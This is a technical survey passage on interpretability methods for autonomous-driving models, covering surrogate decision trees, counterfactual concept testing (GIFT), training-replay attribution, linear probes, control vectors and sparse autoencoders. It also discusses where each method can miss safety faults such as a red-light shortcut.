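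*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) distilled a network that steers a simulated car among randomly walking pedestrians into decision trees. The network receives readings from 64 laser beams covering the 180 degrees in front of the car, and chooses among 11 steering and 11 throttle settings. The researchers built the trees from 200,000 samples, using each action's advantage, an estimate of how much better that action is than the agent's average choice in the same situation. Using the advantage makes confusing two equally safe actions a smaller error than missing an emergency stop.

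In sample scenes, the new tree relied more on obstacles ahead than an ordinary tree did, and the paper calls the new tree's choice of laser beams more meaningful. That makes the new tree more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful to the original network.

None of these studies distils a full planner that drives from several cameras. Even for smaller agents, a tree that imitates well may be too large to read. In *Formal Verification*, a tree with a maximum depth of 15 contained about 1,800 questions. An engineer could follow the 15 or fewer questions that lead to one decision, but could hardly grasp the whole tree. The paper summarises its trees by counting how often each feature appears in the questions. For a driving model, such a count might show that many questions concern the lead car, but not how the model responds to it.

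*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reduces the size of distilled trees by pruning them step by step. Pruning makes a tree easier to read, but removing a branch that applies to very few scenes barely lowers the tree's agreement with the original model. An engineer who uses agreement to decide what to prune will therefore tend to lose the rare cases first.

Letting the tree drive is a useful further test, but success doesn't prove that the tree works like the original network. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree completed all 1,000 steps of a simulated control task in each of 50 runs. But it switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, while the original network applied smooth forces.

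A tree that drives can also reach situations the original agent never encountered, where it has no examples to follow. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a procedure called DAgger to address this. The tree acts for a while, the original agent supplies the action it would have taken in each situation that arose, and the tree trains again with these examples added. For a driving model, this requires a simulator.

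Another option is to use a decision tree as the driving model from the start. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) trained trees directly by reinforcement learning. Their trees matched or outperformed the alternatives, by up to 33 per cent in driving scenarios, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the neural networks. Because such a tree makes the driving decisions, it also explains them, and no agreement score is needed.

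### How a surrogate can agree 98 per cent of the time and miss the fault

Suppose that the driving model stops only for stationary cars, and that the surrogate's rule is "stop at red lights". An engineer compares them on 10,000 frames:

| Scene | Frames | Driving model | Surrogate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, stationary car ahead | 2,800 | Stops | Stops | 100% |
| Red light, no car ahead | 200 | Drives on | Stops | 0% |
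| Green light, clear road | 7,000 | Drives on | Drives on | 100% |
| All scenes | 10,000 | | | 98% |

The surrogate is wrong on all 200 frames in which the model runs a red light, the frames that matter most. For yes-or-no decisions, *Interpreting Blackbox Models* uses the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false stops. The score here would be about 97 per cent, so it would not reveal these errors either.

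With perfect information about the car ahead, training would produce the rule "stop for a stationary car", which matches the model on every frame. But if the object detector misses the stationary car in more than 200 of the 2,800 frames (about 7 per cent), the rule about the light makes fewer errors, and training produces that rule instead. A moderately unreliable detector is therefore enough to give a dangerous model a surrogate that obeys traffic lights.

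Adding more frames of the same kind won't solve the problem, because the proportions stay the same. The engineer should report agreement for each cohort, as in the table. If the recordings contain too few red lights with no car ahead, the engineer can edit the lead car out of ordinary frames and check whether the surrogate predicts the driving model's new decisions.

### GIFT turns counterfactuals into general rules

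Surrogates depend on a list of features chosen in advance. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, instead took their candidate explanations from counterfactual images. Their method has four stages:

1. A counterfactual generator, OCTET for driving scenes, alters many images until the model's decision changes.
2. A vision-language model compares each original image with its altered version and lists the differences in words.
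3. A language model looks for patterns in all these lists and proposes general rules. Its instructions call the two decisions 0 and 1, so it can't simply guess what usually prevents a right turn.
4. A program checks whether each proposed concept is correlated with the decision. For the most promising concepts, an image editor adds or removes the concept and the program runs the model again.

The third stage needs many image pairs because one counterfactual can change many things at once. In an example from Zablocki's talk, parked cars appeared, buildings and streetlights came closer, the sky became cloudier and the car's own dashboard grew brighter. Zablocki and colleagues found that about 20 pairs were enough for a driving classifier, and three were enough for simple pictures of coloured objects.

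The fourth stage is necessary because either language model may introduce errors. Its correlation score is

DI = I(c; y) / H(c),

where I(c; y) is the mutual information between the presence of concept c and the decision y, and H(c) is the uncertainty about whether the concept is present. DI is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the decision always reveals whether the concept is there.

The final test measures the causal concept effect (CaCE). Let M(x) be 1 if the model makes the decision in question for image x, and 0 otherwise. The effect for one image is

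- M(x with c added) − M(x), if the concept is absent from the original;
- M(x) − M(x with c removed), if it is present.

CaCE is the concept's average effect on the decision over all test images. It is 1 if the concept always controls the decision, 0 if it makes no difference on average, and −1 if it always has the opposite effect.

### What GIFT found in a driving classifier

Zablocki and colleagues applied GIFT to a classifier that judges from one image whether the car can turn right. Zemni and colleagues had deliberately trained it to answer "cannot turn right" when there were vehicles on the left. The language model proposed 13 concepts, including a wet road, a bright dashboard and red traffic lights. Three had clearly higher correlation scores than the rest and went on to the editing test:

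| Proposed reason for "cannot turn right" | DI | CaCE | Decisions changed as expected | Decisions changed the opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 7.7% | 51% | 53% | 2% |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 10.3% | 45% | 47% | 2% |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 14.0% | 27% | 29% | 2% |

The correlation scores rank the three concepts in the opposite order to their causal effects. Traffic close to the car had the highest correlation score, but editing it had the smallest effect.

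The three concepts also overlap. Adding dense traffic to an image may add cars to the left lane, so part of the 51 per cent may come from the planted fault. An engineer who didn't already know about the fault could separate the effect of dense traffic from that of cars in the left lane by adding traffic only on the right.

CaCE scores are more useful for ranking explanations of the same model than as absolute measurements. A score of 45 per cent for the left lane, for example, doesn't mean that the lane determines 45 per cent of the model's decisions. In GIFT's tests on pictures of coloured objects, Zablocki and colleagues trained each classifier on a known rule, such as "a metal object is present". A perfect edit should nearly always change the decision of an accurate classifier, but the correct rules scored only between 24 and 72 per cent. Much of the shortfall probably comes from failed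 edits or errors in detecting the concept.

### What a list of tested rules can miss

GIFT can test only the explanations its language model proposes. It ranked the correct rule first for 11 of the 12 coloured-object classifiers. For the twelfth, which detected red metal objects, it proposed "red object" and "metal object" separately, with effects of 43 and 12 per cent. When Zablocki and colleagues combined them by hand, the effect rose to 62 per cent. Explanations proposed from counterfactuals are still much better than unaided guesses. Language models that proposed reasons for the driving classifier's decisions without counterfactuals never suggested the left lane.

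Testing concepts one at a time can also miss their combined effects. In a classifier that judges whether a face is old, editing glasses had an effect of 11.5 per cent and editing a receding hairline 2 per cent, but editing both had an effect of 24.6 per cent. In a driving model, a red light might matter only when the road is wet, and neither concept would look important when tested alone.

GIFT can also miss faults that appear only in rare scenes. If 2 per cent of frames show a red light with no car ahead, a random sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. GIFT might still find that the model runs the light in such scenes, because OCTET could remove the lead car from a more common red-light scene and show that the model then drives on. It would probably miss a response to something that is rare in the data and that the generator can't draw well.

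Averaging can cancel out opposite effects as well. Suppose that adding rain makes a model stop in 20 of 100 scenes where it would have driven on, and drive on in 20 others where it would have stopped. The CaCE is zero, although rain changed 40 decisions. Zablocki and colleagues show that

CaCE = PNS₁ − PNS₀,

where PNS₁ is the share of images in which the edits change the decision in the expected direction and PNS₀ the share in which they change it the opposite way. Reporting both would reveal the effect of the rain. However, a concept with opposite effects may also have a correlation score close to zero, in which case GIFT would discard it before any editing. The engineer should therefore test safety-critical concepts such as red lights even if they fail the correlation check. In the right-turn study, red lights had a DI of 0.8 per cent and never reached the editing test.

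GIFT also needs a set of starting images. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement by searching for text prompts whose generated images strongly activate a classifier. A language model then describes the classifier's behaviour. This could help an auditor who has no driving data, but DEXTER was developed for image classifiers, and an image that strongly activates a model may not resemble anything on the road.

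### Tracing behaviour back to training experiences

Surrogates and GIFT relate a model's decisions to features of the scene. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, relate them to what happened during training. Their agent learned to drive in CARLA by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with a value for every action in every situation. After each action, the agent updates the table:

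Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and α is the size of the update step. The term with γ adds the value of the best next action a′, and is left out when a crash or similar event ends the episode.

The agent drove a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Every 0.2 seconds it chose one of nine combinations of steering and pedal inputs, based on seven features such as speed, position in the lane and distance to an object. Irfan and colleagues logged every update and labelled an update a bad experience if it involved a collision, leaving the road, or a smaller hazard such as failing to yield to a pedestrian.

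They then replayed the log in its original order, from the same starting table, in three ways. The complete replay, FULL, reproduces the trained agent exactly. SKIP leaves out the bad experiences. NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes their penalties, so a crash still ends the episode without costing anything extra. Training had six stages, and the table shows how many of 40 test drives reached the goal after each:

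| Training stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did more harm than removing the experiences altogether. Without its penalty, a dangerous action still earns a reward for progress along the road, so the agent may learn to choose it.

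In the global result, some of the fall from 33 to 0 may come from training on fewer updates rather than from removing bad experiences in particular. The bad experiences made up 75,614 of the 344,627 updates in the last stage, or about 22 per cent, and Irfan and colleagues didn't remove the same number of ordinary updates for comparison. They also trained each stage only once.

### Finding the experiences behind one decision

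D'BEAST can also explain single decisions. Irfan and colleagues looked at cases where FULL reached the goal and one of the altered agents failed. They picked a moment, shortly before the failure, when FULL would have acted differently, and searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounted for the difference.

In one case, FULL scored braking and steering left 6.14 higher than accelerating straight ahead. The search led to episode 435, in which accelerating straight ahead in the same situation had taken the car off the road. Without that experience, the margin became −1.49 and the agent chose to accelerate. With the experience but not its penalty, the margin was 0.48. So the experience itself contributed 1.97 to the margin in favour of braking, and its penalty another 5.66.

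In 46 of 47 such decisions, the search found a group of experiences that made FULL choose the failing agent's action. A single experience was enough in 25. Removing equally many random bad experiences from elsewhere in the log never changed a decision, which is unsurprising because most entries in a table don't affect one another. A stricter control, which removed ordinary experiences of the failing agent's action in the same situation, changed 6 of the 26 decisions that had such experiences, so bad experiences were not always the only explanation.

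Many of these choices may also have been close, and a small edit can reverse a near tie. In the full task, the median gap between the two best actions was only 0.009. Most of the explained situations also lay on the failing agent's route, and FULL passed through only 38 of the 140, so many of the explanations concern what FULL would have done rather than what it did.

The list of events limits what D'BEAST can find. It has no entry for running a red light, and the agent's seven features don't include traffic lights. A hazard that never occurred in training can't appear in the log. The goal counts can also hide opposite effects, since an altered agent's successes from starting positions where FULL fails might offset its failures from positions where FULL succeeds.

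### Does a method that repeats training count as post-hoc?

D'BEAST is post-hoc in the sense that it produces its explanations after training and leaves the trained agent unchanged. But the developer must have saved the starting table and every update in order, including its step size. An outside auditor who receives only the trained model can't use the method.

The replay shows only how the recorded updates produced this table. Because it keeps the rest of the log fixed, it can't show what a new round of training without these experiences would have produced. An agent that had never received a penalty for leaving the road would have explored differently and recorded other experiences.

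Irfan and colleagues don't report computing times, but each update is a short calculation on a table. Replaying the last stage once takes at most 344,627 updates, and the search for a local explanation repeats the replay for each group of experiences it tries. For a large neural network, each replay would be a new training run, so explaining 47 decisions with ten candidate groups each would take 470 runs. In practice, an engineer would have to estimate each group's effect instead, and Irfan and colleagues note that such estimates would need their own accuracy checks.

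An imitation-trained model has no penalties to neutralise, but an engineer could still retrain it without some of the recordings. To investigate the red-light fault, the engineer could leave out the scenes in which a stationary car waits at the light. If the new model stopped at red lights on an empty road, this would suggest that the original model had learned its shortcut from those scenes. As with ROAR, though, the retrained model is not the one on the road, so the engineer would still have to test the original for the shortcut.

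## Reading a model's internal representations

An engineer with access to a driving model's activations can look for a representation of the traffic light's colour. Showing that the model uses this representation is much harder, and requires a test such as changing it and measuring whether the braking changes.

### Choosing a layer and recording activations

The engineer first picks a layer that has combined the inputs but not yet reduced them to a plan. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the layer just before scoring, which gives a single vector of moderate length, such as 256 numbers, for each candidate trajectory. In the planner that Gagvani and colleagues built, the obvious choice is the query, a vector of 384 numbers that gathers the route command, the car's past motion and the image information before the planner produces trajectories. They studied the query after each of the planner's four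 processing blocks.

The best layer to read can depend on what the engineer wants to find. Tao, Liu and colleagues examined three driving world models that also plan the car's path in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026). In two of the models, both with 30 layers, roads were easiest to locate at layer 7, while layer 15 was better for determining where cars were relative to one another and whether they were moving. The researchers sampled only three layers per model, so the best layers may lie between the ones they tested.

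The engineer records activations by running the frozen model on many scenes and storing the chosen vector for each, together with any labels. The files can be large; Tao and colleagues needed 3.8 terabytes for about 75,000 scenes and nine layers. Each drive should go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split would let a probe score well by recognising the street. Motzkus and Bernhard held out entire drives and also checked how easily a classifier could identify a frame's drive from the recorded features.

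### Training a linear probe

For a yes-or-no quantity such as "the light is red", a linear probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the recorded vector, w a list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only w and b, so that p is close to 1 when the light is red and close to 0 when it isn't. For a continuous quantity, such as the distance to the lead car, the engineer leaves out σ and fits w · h + b to the measured distance.

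The probe is deliberately simple. A large network trained on the same activations might compute the colour of the light itself, so its success would reveal little about the driving model. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so if it succeeds, the driving model must already have done most of the processing needed to identify the colour.

A high score still needs a comparison, because the quantity may have been easy to read before the model processed anything. The engineer therefore trains a second probe on the raw inputs and reports the difference:

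gain = score from activations − score from raw inputs.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares its probes for the future positions of surrounding vehicles with linear probes trained directly on the planners' inputs, which are lists of vehicles and map elements. For a camera-based model, this baseline is easier to beat, because a weighted sum of pixels can hardly detect a traffic light. A probe on the same network with random weights would be a harder baseline.

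### Readable information may go unused

As Madsen and colleagues put it, a probe shows that information is "decodable, not that the model uses it". Suppose the recorded vector has just two numbers, h₁ for a car ahead and h₂ for a red light, and the model brakes whenever h₁ is 1. A probe with weights (0, 1) detects the red light perfectly, but changing h₂ never affects braking. This can easily happen in a trained network, which may compute the light's colour because an auxiliary training task rewarded it, or because a pretrained image encoder supplies the colour along with other features.

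A probe can also score well without detecting what it is named after. On the 10,000 frames of the surrogate example, a "red light" probe that detected only the car in the lane would be right 98 per cent of the time but wrong at every red light with an empty lane. Probes, like surrogates, therefore need testing on separate cohorts.

### From a readable direction to a control

The weights w define a direction in the space of activations. If the model uses that direction, moving the activations along it should change the output predictably. Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, tested this on the motion transformers Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. These networks use road users' past movement, the map and the traffic lights to forecast where those users will go, so they are closely related to driving models but don't drive.

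Taş and Wagner sorted recorded movements into classes, such as low speed (below 25 km/h), moderate speed and high speed (above 50 km/h), and trained linear probes to recognise the classes. They trained the probes alongside the forecasting models but blocked the probes' gradients, so the probes did not affect what the models learned.

They then built control vectors, which are directions that should raise or lower one quantity. For speed, they took activations from slow and fast road users, subtracted one set from the other and extracted the main direction of the differences, v. During a forecast, they replaced each activation h of the past movement with

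h′ = h + τv,

where τ sets the strength. A refined version of the vector, fitted with the help of a sparse autoencoder, was almost calibrated in percentages: setting τ to −50 lowered the forecast speed by roughly 50 per cent. The refinement itself brought only a small gain. A straight line already accounted for 96.9 per cent of the variation in speed without it, and for 98.4 per cent with it.

The control vectors worked better on the dataset where the speed probe was more accurate. On one dataset, the probe was 94.5 per cent accurate and a straight line fitted the effect of the plain control vector well (R² = 0.969). On the other, the probe was 75.3 per cent accurate and the fit was poor (R² = 0.275). With only two datasets, this is suggestive at best. Taş and Wagner also used the control to correct a forecaster for slower traffic. After they halved the future speeds in the test data, a setting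 of −50 reduced the average error of the best forecast from 3.27 to 1.17 metres. They knew the size of the slowdown in advance, although settings of −30 and −70 also helped.

These experiments show that the speed direction affects the output, which a probe alone could not show. The direction's meaning is less clear. The speed vector was only 10.9 degrees from the "pedestrian to vehicle" vector and 11.5 degrees from the acceleration vector, whereas two random directions in 128 dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart. "Faster", "accelerating" and "more like a vehicle" are therefore nearly the same edit, and the label depends on which examples the engineer compared.

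Whether a control works also depends on the choice of examples. When Taş and Wagner contrasted moderate with high speeds instead of low with high, the straight-line fit became worse than predicting the average (R² = −0.734). The direction control failed in one of their examples, a vehicle turning left. Pushing the vehicle further left made it speed up, and a strong push to the right made it stand still. They suspect that the push to the right cancelled the left turn in the recorded movement, so that the vehicle seemed never to have moved.

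### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only features that an engineer has labeled. Examining individual neurons doesn't solve this, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is designed to separate them without labels.

If x is the recorded activation, the autoencoder calculates

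z = TopK(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c,

and training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² small. Each entry of z says how active one feature is, and the matching column of D is the direction that this feature adds to the activation. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. For example, if Wx + b is (0.2, 1.5, 0.9, 0.1) and k is 2, then z is (0, 1.5, 0.9, 0), and the reconstruction is 1.5 times the second direction plus 0.9 times the third, plus the constant c. Older designs achieve sparsity with a penalty on the size of z instead.

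The limit forces the autoencoder to describe each scene with a few features, in the hope that each will stand for something recognisable. This is not guaranteed, because training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a feature that combines "car ahead" with "wet road" can serve that purpose. Some features never become active, and designers usually add a term to the training objective to revive these "dead" features.

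### Naming features and measuring their effects

Motzkus and Bernhard name a feature by collecting the scenes that activate it most and looking for what those scenes have in common. They also group features that tend to be active together, since naming a group is quicker than naming each member. A third source of evidence is a relevance map, which traces a candidate's score back through one feature to the camera image.

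They warn that these maps can be misleading. A feature may represent the weather or the overall layout of the scene, which a bright patch cannot show, or it may depend on the car's speed rather than the image. In GTRS, one of their two planners, the convolutional layers also tend to produce high values in the centre of the image regardless of the feature.

A feature can be active without affecting the decision. To estimate its effect on a score f, Motzkus and Bernhard begin with attribution patching:

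αᵢ = (∂f/∂zᵢ) × (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ),

where zᵢ is the feature's activity in this scene and z̄ᵢ its average over the data. This needs one gradient calculation for all features at once. For the most promising features they then use activation patching, which replaces zᵢ with its average, runs the rest of the planner again and records how far the score moves:

effect = average of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ set to z̄ᵢ)|.

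Attribution patching and activation patching can disagree. Suppose a score is 2 − z but cannot fall below zero, where z is the value of a feature that averages 1 and is currently 3. The score and its gradient are both 0, so attribution patching gives the feature no effect. Activation patching lowers the feature to its average of 1, which raises the score to 1. Activation patching is therefore the better test, but it may never be run on a feature that attribution patching, the quicker estimate, wrongly rates at zero in most scenes. Like occlusion, patching one feature at a time can miss features that can substitute for each other.

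One of Motzkus and Bernhard's scenes shows why they measure both a feature's activity and its effect on the chosen trajectory. The car drove straight through a junction where it could have turned left. A feature associated with yellow road markings at left turns was highly active, so the planner had detected the markings. The feature's attribution to the chosen trajectory was negative, which means the markings counted against going straight.

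### What the features of GTRS and iPad revealed

Motzkus and Bernhard applied these steps to GTRS and iPad, two planners that score candidate trajectories. GTRS gives separate scores for properties such as progress, collision avoidance and traffic-light compliance. iPad refines a small set of proposals step by step and focuses on one overall score, which makes it harder to link features to particular driving rules.

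Twelve autoencoders were trained for GTRS, and each was inserted into the planner to measure the extended NAVSIM score. The table shows seven. A Matryoshka autoencoder learns features in nested groups, so that the first few give a rough reconstruction. An archetypal autoencoder builds each feature's direction from a mixture of recorded activations.

| Autoencoder | Features | Active at once (k) | Variance explained | Driving score |
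|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GTRS) | – | – | – | 0.524 |
| TopK | 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| TopK | 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| TopK (chosen) | 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 99.6% | 0.524 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 87.3% | 0.151 |

Better reconstruction didn't reliably lead to better driving. The version with 128 features explained more variance than the one with 64 but scored much lower. One version with 1,024 features beat the original planner by 0.028 points although nobody had removed or edited anything, so the gain came from its reconstruction errors alone. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the version with 256 features because it had no dead features and its features best matched the car's speed, acceleration and route command.

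Several features were most active when a vehicle was ahead, but differed in their sensitivity to the vehicle's distance, type and colour. Patching showed that, as a group, these features influenced every score GTRS gives, including traffic-light compliance. Motzkus and Bernhard single out feature 58 and conclude that the planner associates a close lead vehicle with traffic-light compliance because the two often occur together in the data, and not only because of the light itself.

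This is the closest example in a published planner to the red-light shortcut, but the evidence does not show that GTRS relies on that shortcut. Motzkus and Bernhard measured the effect on the traffic-light score and did not test whether GTRS would drive through a red light when the lane was empty. They also used only the ten scenes that activated each feature most. If many of those scenes showed cars queuing at red lights, the feature might respond to the lights as well as the cars, and its influence on the score would be partly justified.

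When Motzkus and Bernhard switched from the best-scoring trajectories to ones likely to hit the lead vehicle, the same group of features had a much stronger effect on the collision scores. This is reassuring, because the effect should be stronger if the planner takes that vehicle into account.

The clearest finding about iPad is that it seems to ignore what is behind the car. Removing the rear camera's image did not change the activity of any feature, and there was no measurable gradient from the planner's prediction back to that camera. Together these results are good evidence because the first covers a large change to the image and the second a tiny one. The conclusion does not depend on knowing what any feature represents. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM also ignore what is behind the car, but they did not test any.

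Using scores to name features can be misleading. A high traffic-light score means that the planner detected no sign of a violation, so a scene without a traffic light gets the maximum score. The lowest-scoring scenes are therefore more informative than the highest-scoring ones.

### Removing three features from GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by setting features 177, 59 and 71 to zero in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it negatively influenced several scores, and the other two because they correlated closely with it and also influenced several scores.

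| Measure | With autoencoder | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall extended score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The edited planner scored about 0.069, or 13 per cent, higher than the original planner's 0.524, but it made clearly less progress. In the published examples, it replaces fast, risky trajectories with more moderate ones.

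The experiment has no control in which other features are removed, so it is hard to say how much of the gain depends on these three, especially since the unedited autoencoder with 1,024 features achieved about two-fifths of it through reconstruction errors. Motzkus and Bernhard report the scores on NAVSIM's evaluation data but do not say whether they selected the features on separate scenes. If they used the same scenes for both, the gain on new scenes could be smaller. Selecting three features is less likely to overfit than retraining a network, but a test on held-out scenes would show whether the gain holds.

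They describe the result as improved "closed-loop behavior", although their introduction calls NAVSIM an open-loop benchmark. Because the edit makes the planner more cautious, the edited GTRS could lose points in a closed-loop test for driving too slowly, as SafeDrive did.

The result also does not depend on interpreting the features, since Motzkus and Bernhard selected all three by their influence on the scores and never say what any of them represents. It does not help answer the red-light question either, because traffic-light compliance was almost perfect before the edit and had little room to improve.

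### Features of a single-camera planner

Gagvani and colleagues studied their own smaller planner, which uses one front camera, four seconds of past motion and a route command (straight, left or right). They trained one sparse autoencoder for each of the planner's four blocks. Each autoencoder has 384 features, at most 24 of which are active at once. They used 415,663 activations from Waymo recordings for training and 106,360 for validation.

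The researchers looked for groups of features in the last block that tend to be active in the same scenes. They discarded features that were active in fewer than 0.5 per cent or more than half of the scenes, then linked pairs with a correlation of at least 0.35, and found four groups. The scenes that activated each group most showed slow driving straight ahead, fast driving straight ahead, left turns and right turns. A different grouping method put 94.3 per cent of the features in the same groups.

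Gagvani and colleagues recovered the route command with 98.3 per cent accuracy by assigning each scene to its most active group. The autoencoder was trained without labels, so this shows that its features are well organised. But the command is one of the planner's inputs and enters the vector that the autoencoder reconstructs. A probe on the raw inputs would be right every time, so the groups are less accurate than that baseline. Their accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight driving, 92.9 for left turns and 86.4 for right turns. For these to average 98.3, straight driving must make up between 78 and 89 per cent of the scenes, so always answering "straight" would be right that often.

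Speed, which separates the two groups for straight driving, can be read from the recorded motion as well. So Gagvani and colleagues checked how much the features depend on the image. They took 9,000 camera images and ran the planner on each with all three commands and with two motion histories, one stopped and one moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs:

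| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route command | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Command and motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with command, motion or both | 18.5% |

The image therefore plays a part in about a third of the variation. With a combined effect, for instance, changing the command from "straight" to "left" alters the features differently at a junction than on an open road. Gagvani and colleagues take the combined effects as evidence that the planner merges the image with the command and the vehicle's motion. But the autoencoder could produce some of these effects. Only 24 features can be active at once, so a feature driven by the image can displace one driven by the command even if the planner just adds the two signals.

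The shares also depend on the test conditions. Pairing every image with every command produces commands to turn left where no road leads left, which may exaggerate the command's share compared with ordinary driving. A factor that accounts for much of the variation in the features also doesn't necessarily have much influence on the plan.

### Comparing visual response with steering

Gagvani and colleagues used their edited images to connect the features with things in the scene. The pipeline produced 615 edits from 1,000 scenes, including 193 lights turned from green to red, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. They measured how each feature's activity changed with the edit. Separately, they manually increased each feature's activity in the scenes where it was naturally most active, decoded the result, ran the rest of the planner and measured the change in braking. Researchers call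 this kind of intervention on features steering, a term unrelated to steering the car.

Changing some features had strong, consistent causal effects on the planner's output. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all of its test scenes, by 0.7 standard deviations on average. Changing feature 326 moved the car's final position sideways almost as reliably.

The link between what a feature responds to and how it affects braking was much weaker. Gagvani and colleagues took the features that responded most to the three edits that should make a car stop, and compared each feature's response with its effect on braking. For example, if a feature became more active when the light turned red, raising it by hand should increase braking. The effect was in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, against about 50 per cent by chance. The correlation between the size of the response and the size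 of the effect was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the other.

A weak match could result from how the two effects were measured. Editing an image changes many features at once, while the intervention changes only one. The two measurements also come from different scenes, and Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that flawed edits may have distorted the image-editing results. Still, an engineer who named a feature "red light" because it responded to red lights would often be wrong to expect that increasing it would make the model brake more.

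Ordinary driving data are no better a guide to the effect of raising a feature. For 56.7 per cent of 270 features, the correlation between the feature's natural activity and braking had the same sign as the effect that raising the feature had on braking. For the curvature of the path, the signs matched for 40.3 per cent. For example, feature 137 belongs to the group for fast, straight driving, yet raising it makes the planner brake more than raising any other reliable feature does.

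Gagvani and colleagues also trained a small network to correct the planner's scores. It reduced the error of the selected trajectory by 3.44 per cent using the sparse features, 2.74 per cent using the raw activations, and 2.86 per cent using a new encoder of the same size, trained for the task. The sparse features seem to put useful information in a convenient form, but most of the improvement was possible without them. All the tests were open-loop, so nobody knows how editing a feature would affect the car over several seconds of driving.

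### Testing a feature's name

In both studies, changing certain features changes the planner's output, and the effects can be large. The names rest on weaker evidence, mostly a person's reading of the scenes that activate a feature most. In those scenes several things tend to occur together, so more than one name will fit. For feature 58 of GTRS, an engineer could separate three candidates with four versions of the same junction:

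| Scene | "Car ahead" | "Red light" | "Car waiting at a red light" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, car ahead | Active | Active | Active |
| Red light, empty lane | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Green light, car ahead | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Green light, empty lane | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

If the most activating scenes are all of the first kind, they can't distinguish the names. The second and third rows together can, if the edits are clean and the engineer writes down the expected pattern before looking. The last row can't distinguish the names either, but if the feature is active there, none of them fits.

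Tao and colleagues tested names for units more systematically. They labelled 300 camera images with the positions of cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights, found the unit in each autoencoder that best matched each kind of object, and checked the match on separate drives. In the autoencoders trained on their full dataset, even these units matched only loosely, with an average score between 0.21 and 0.35 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

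The results also confirm that an autoencoder's reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how meaningful its features are. An ordinary TopK autoencoder explained 68.0 per cent of the variance and a Matryoshka version explained 66.8 per cent, but the Matryoshka version matched the objects better, scoring 0.34 against 0.24.

Tao and colleagues then prevented two simulated collisions in a planner called SimWAM. In one scene they strengthened a unit associated with the rear of cars, and in the other they removed one associated with roads. In both, the car approached more slowly and no longer hit a truck. But the edits were 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the original activations, which probably takes the planner far outside anything in its training. Tao and colleagues had also searched for edits that worked on these same two scenes, and each test covered a single four-second plan.

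### Do the same features appear in every training run?

An autoencoder starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose measured this on language models. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired up the features and counted two as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the directions are identical.

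Only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both training runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B. For a smaller autoencoder on Pythia 160M, the figure was 42 per cent. TopK autoencoders, which both driving studies use, were less consistent between runs than the older type with a sparsity penalty. Features found in only one run often had convincing descriptions, so a convincing description is not evidence that another run would find the same feature.

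Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. The two studies used different models and sizes, and Paulo and Belrose applied a stricter definition of a match, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

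Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise, but each run divided that region differently.

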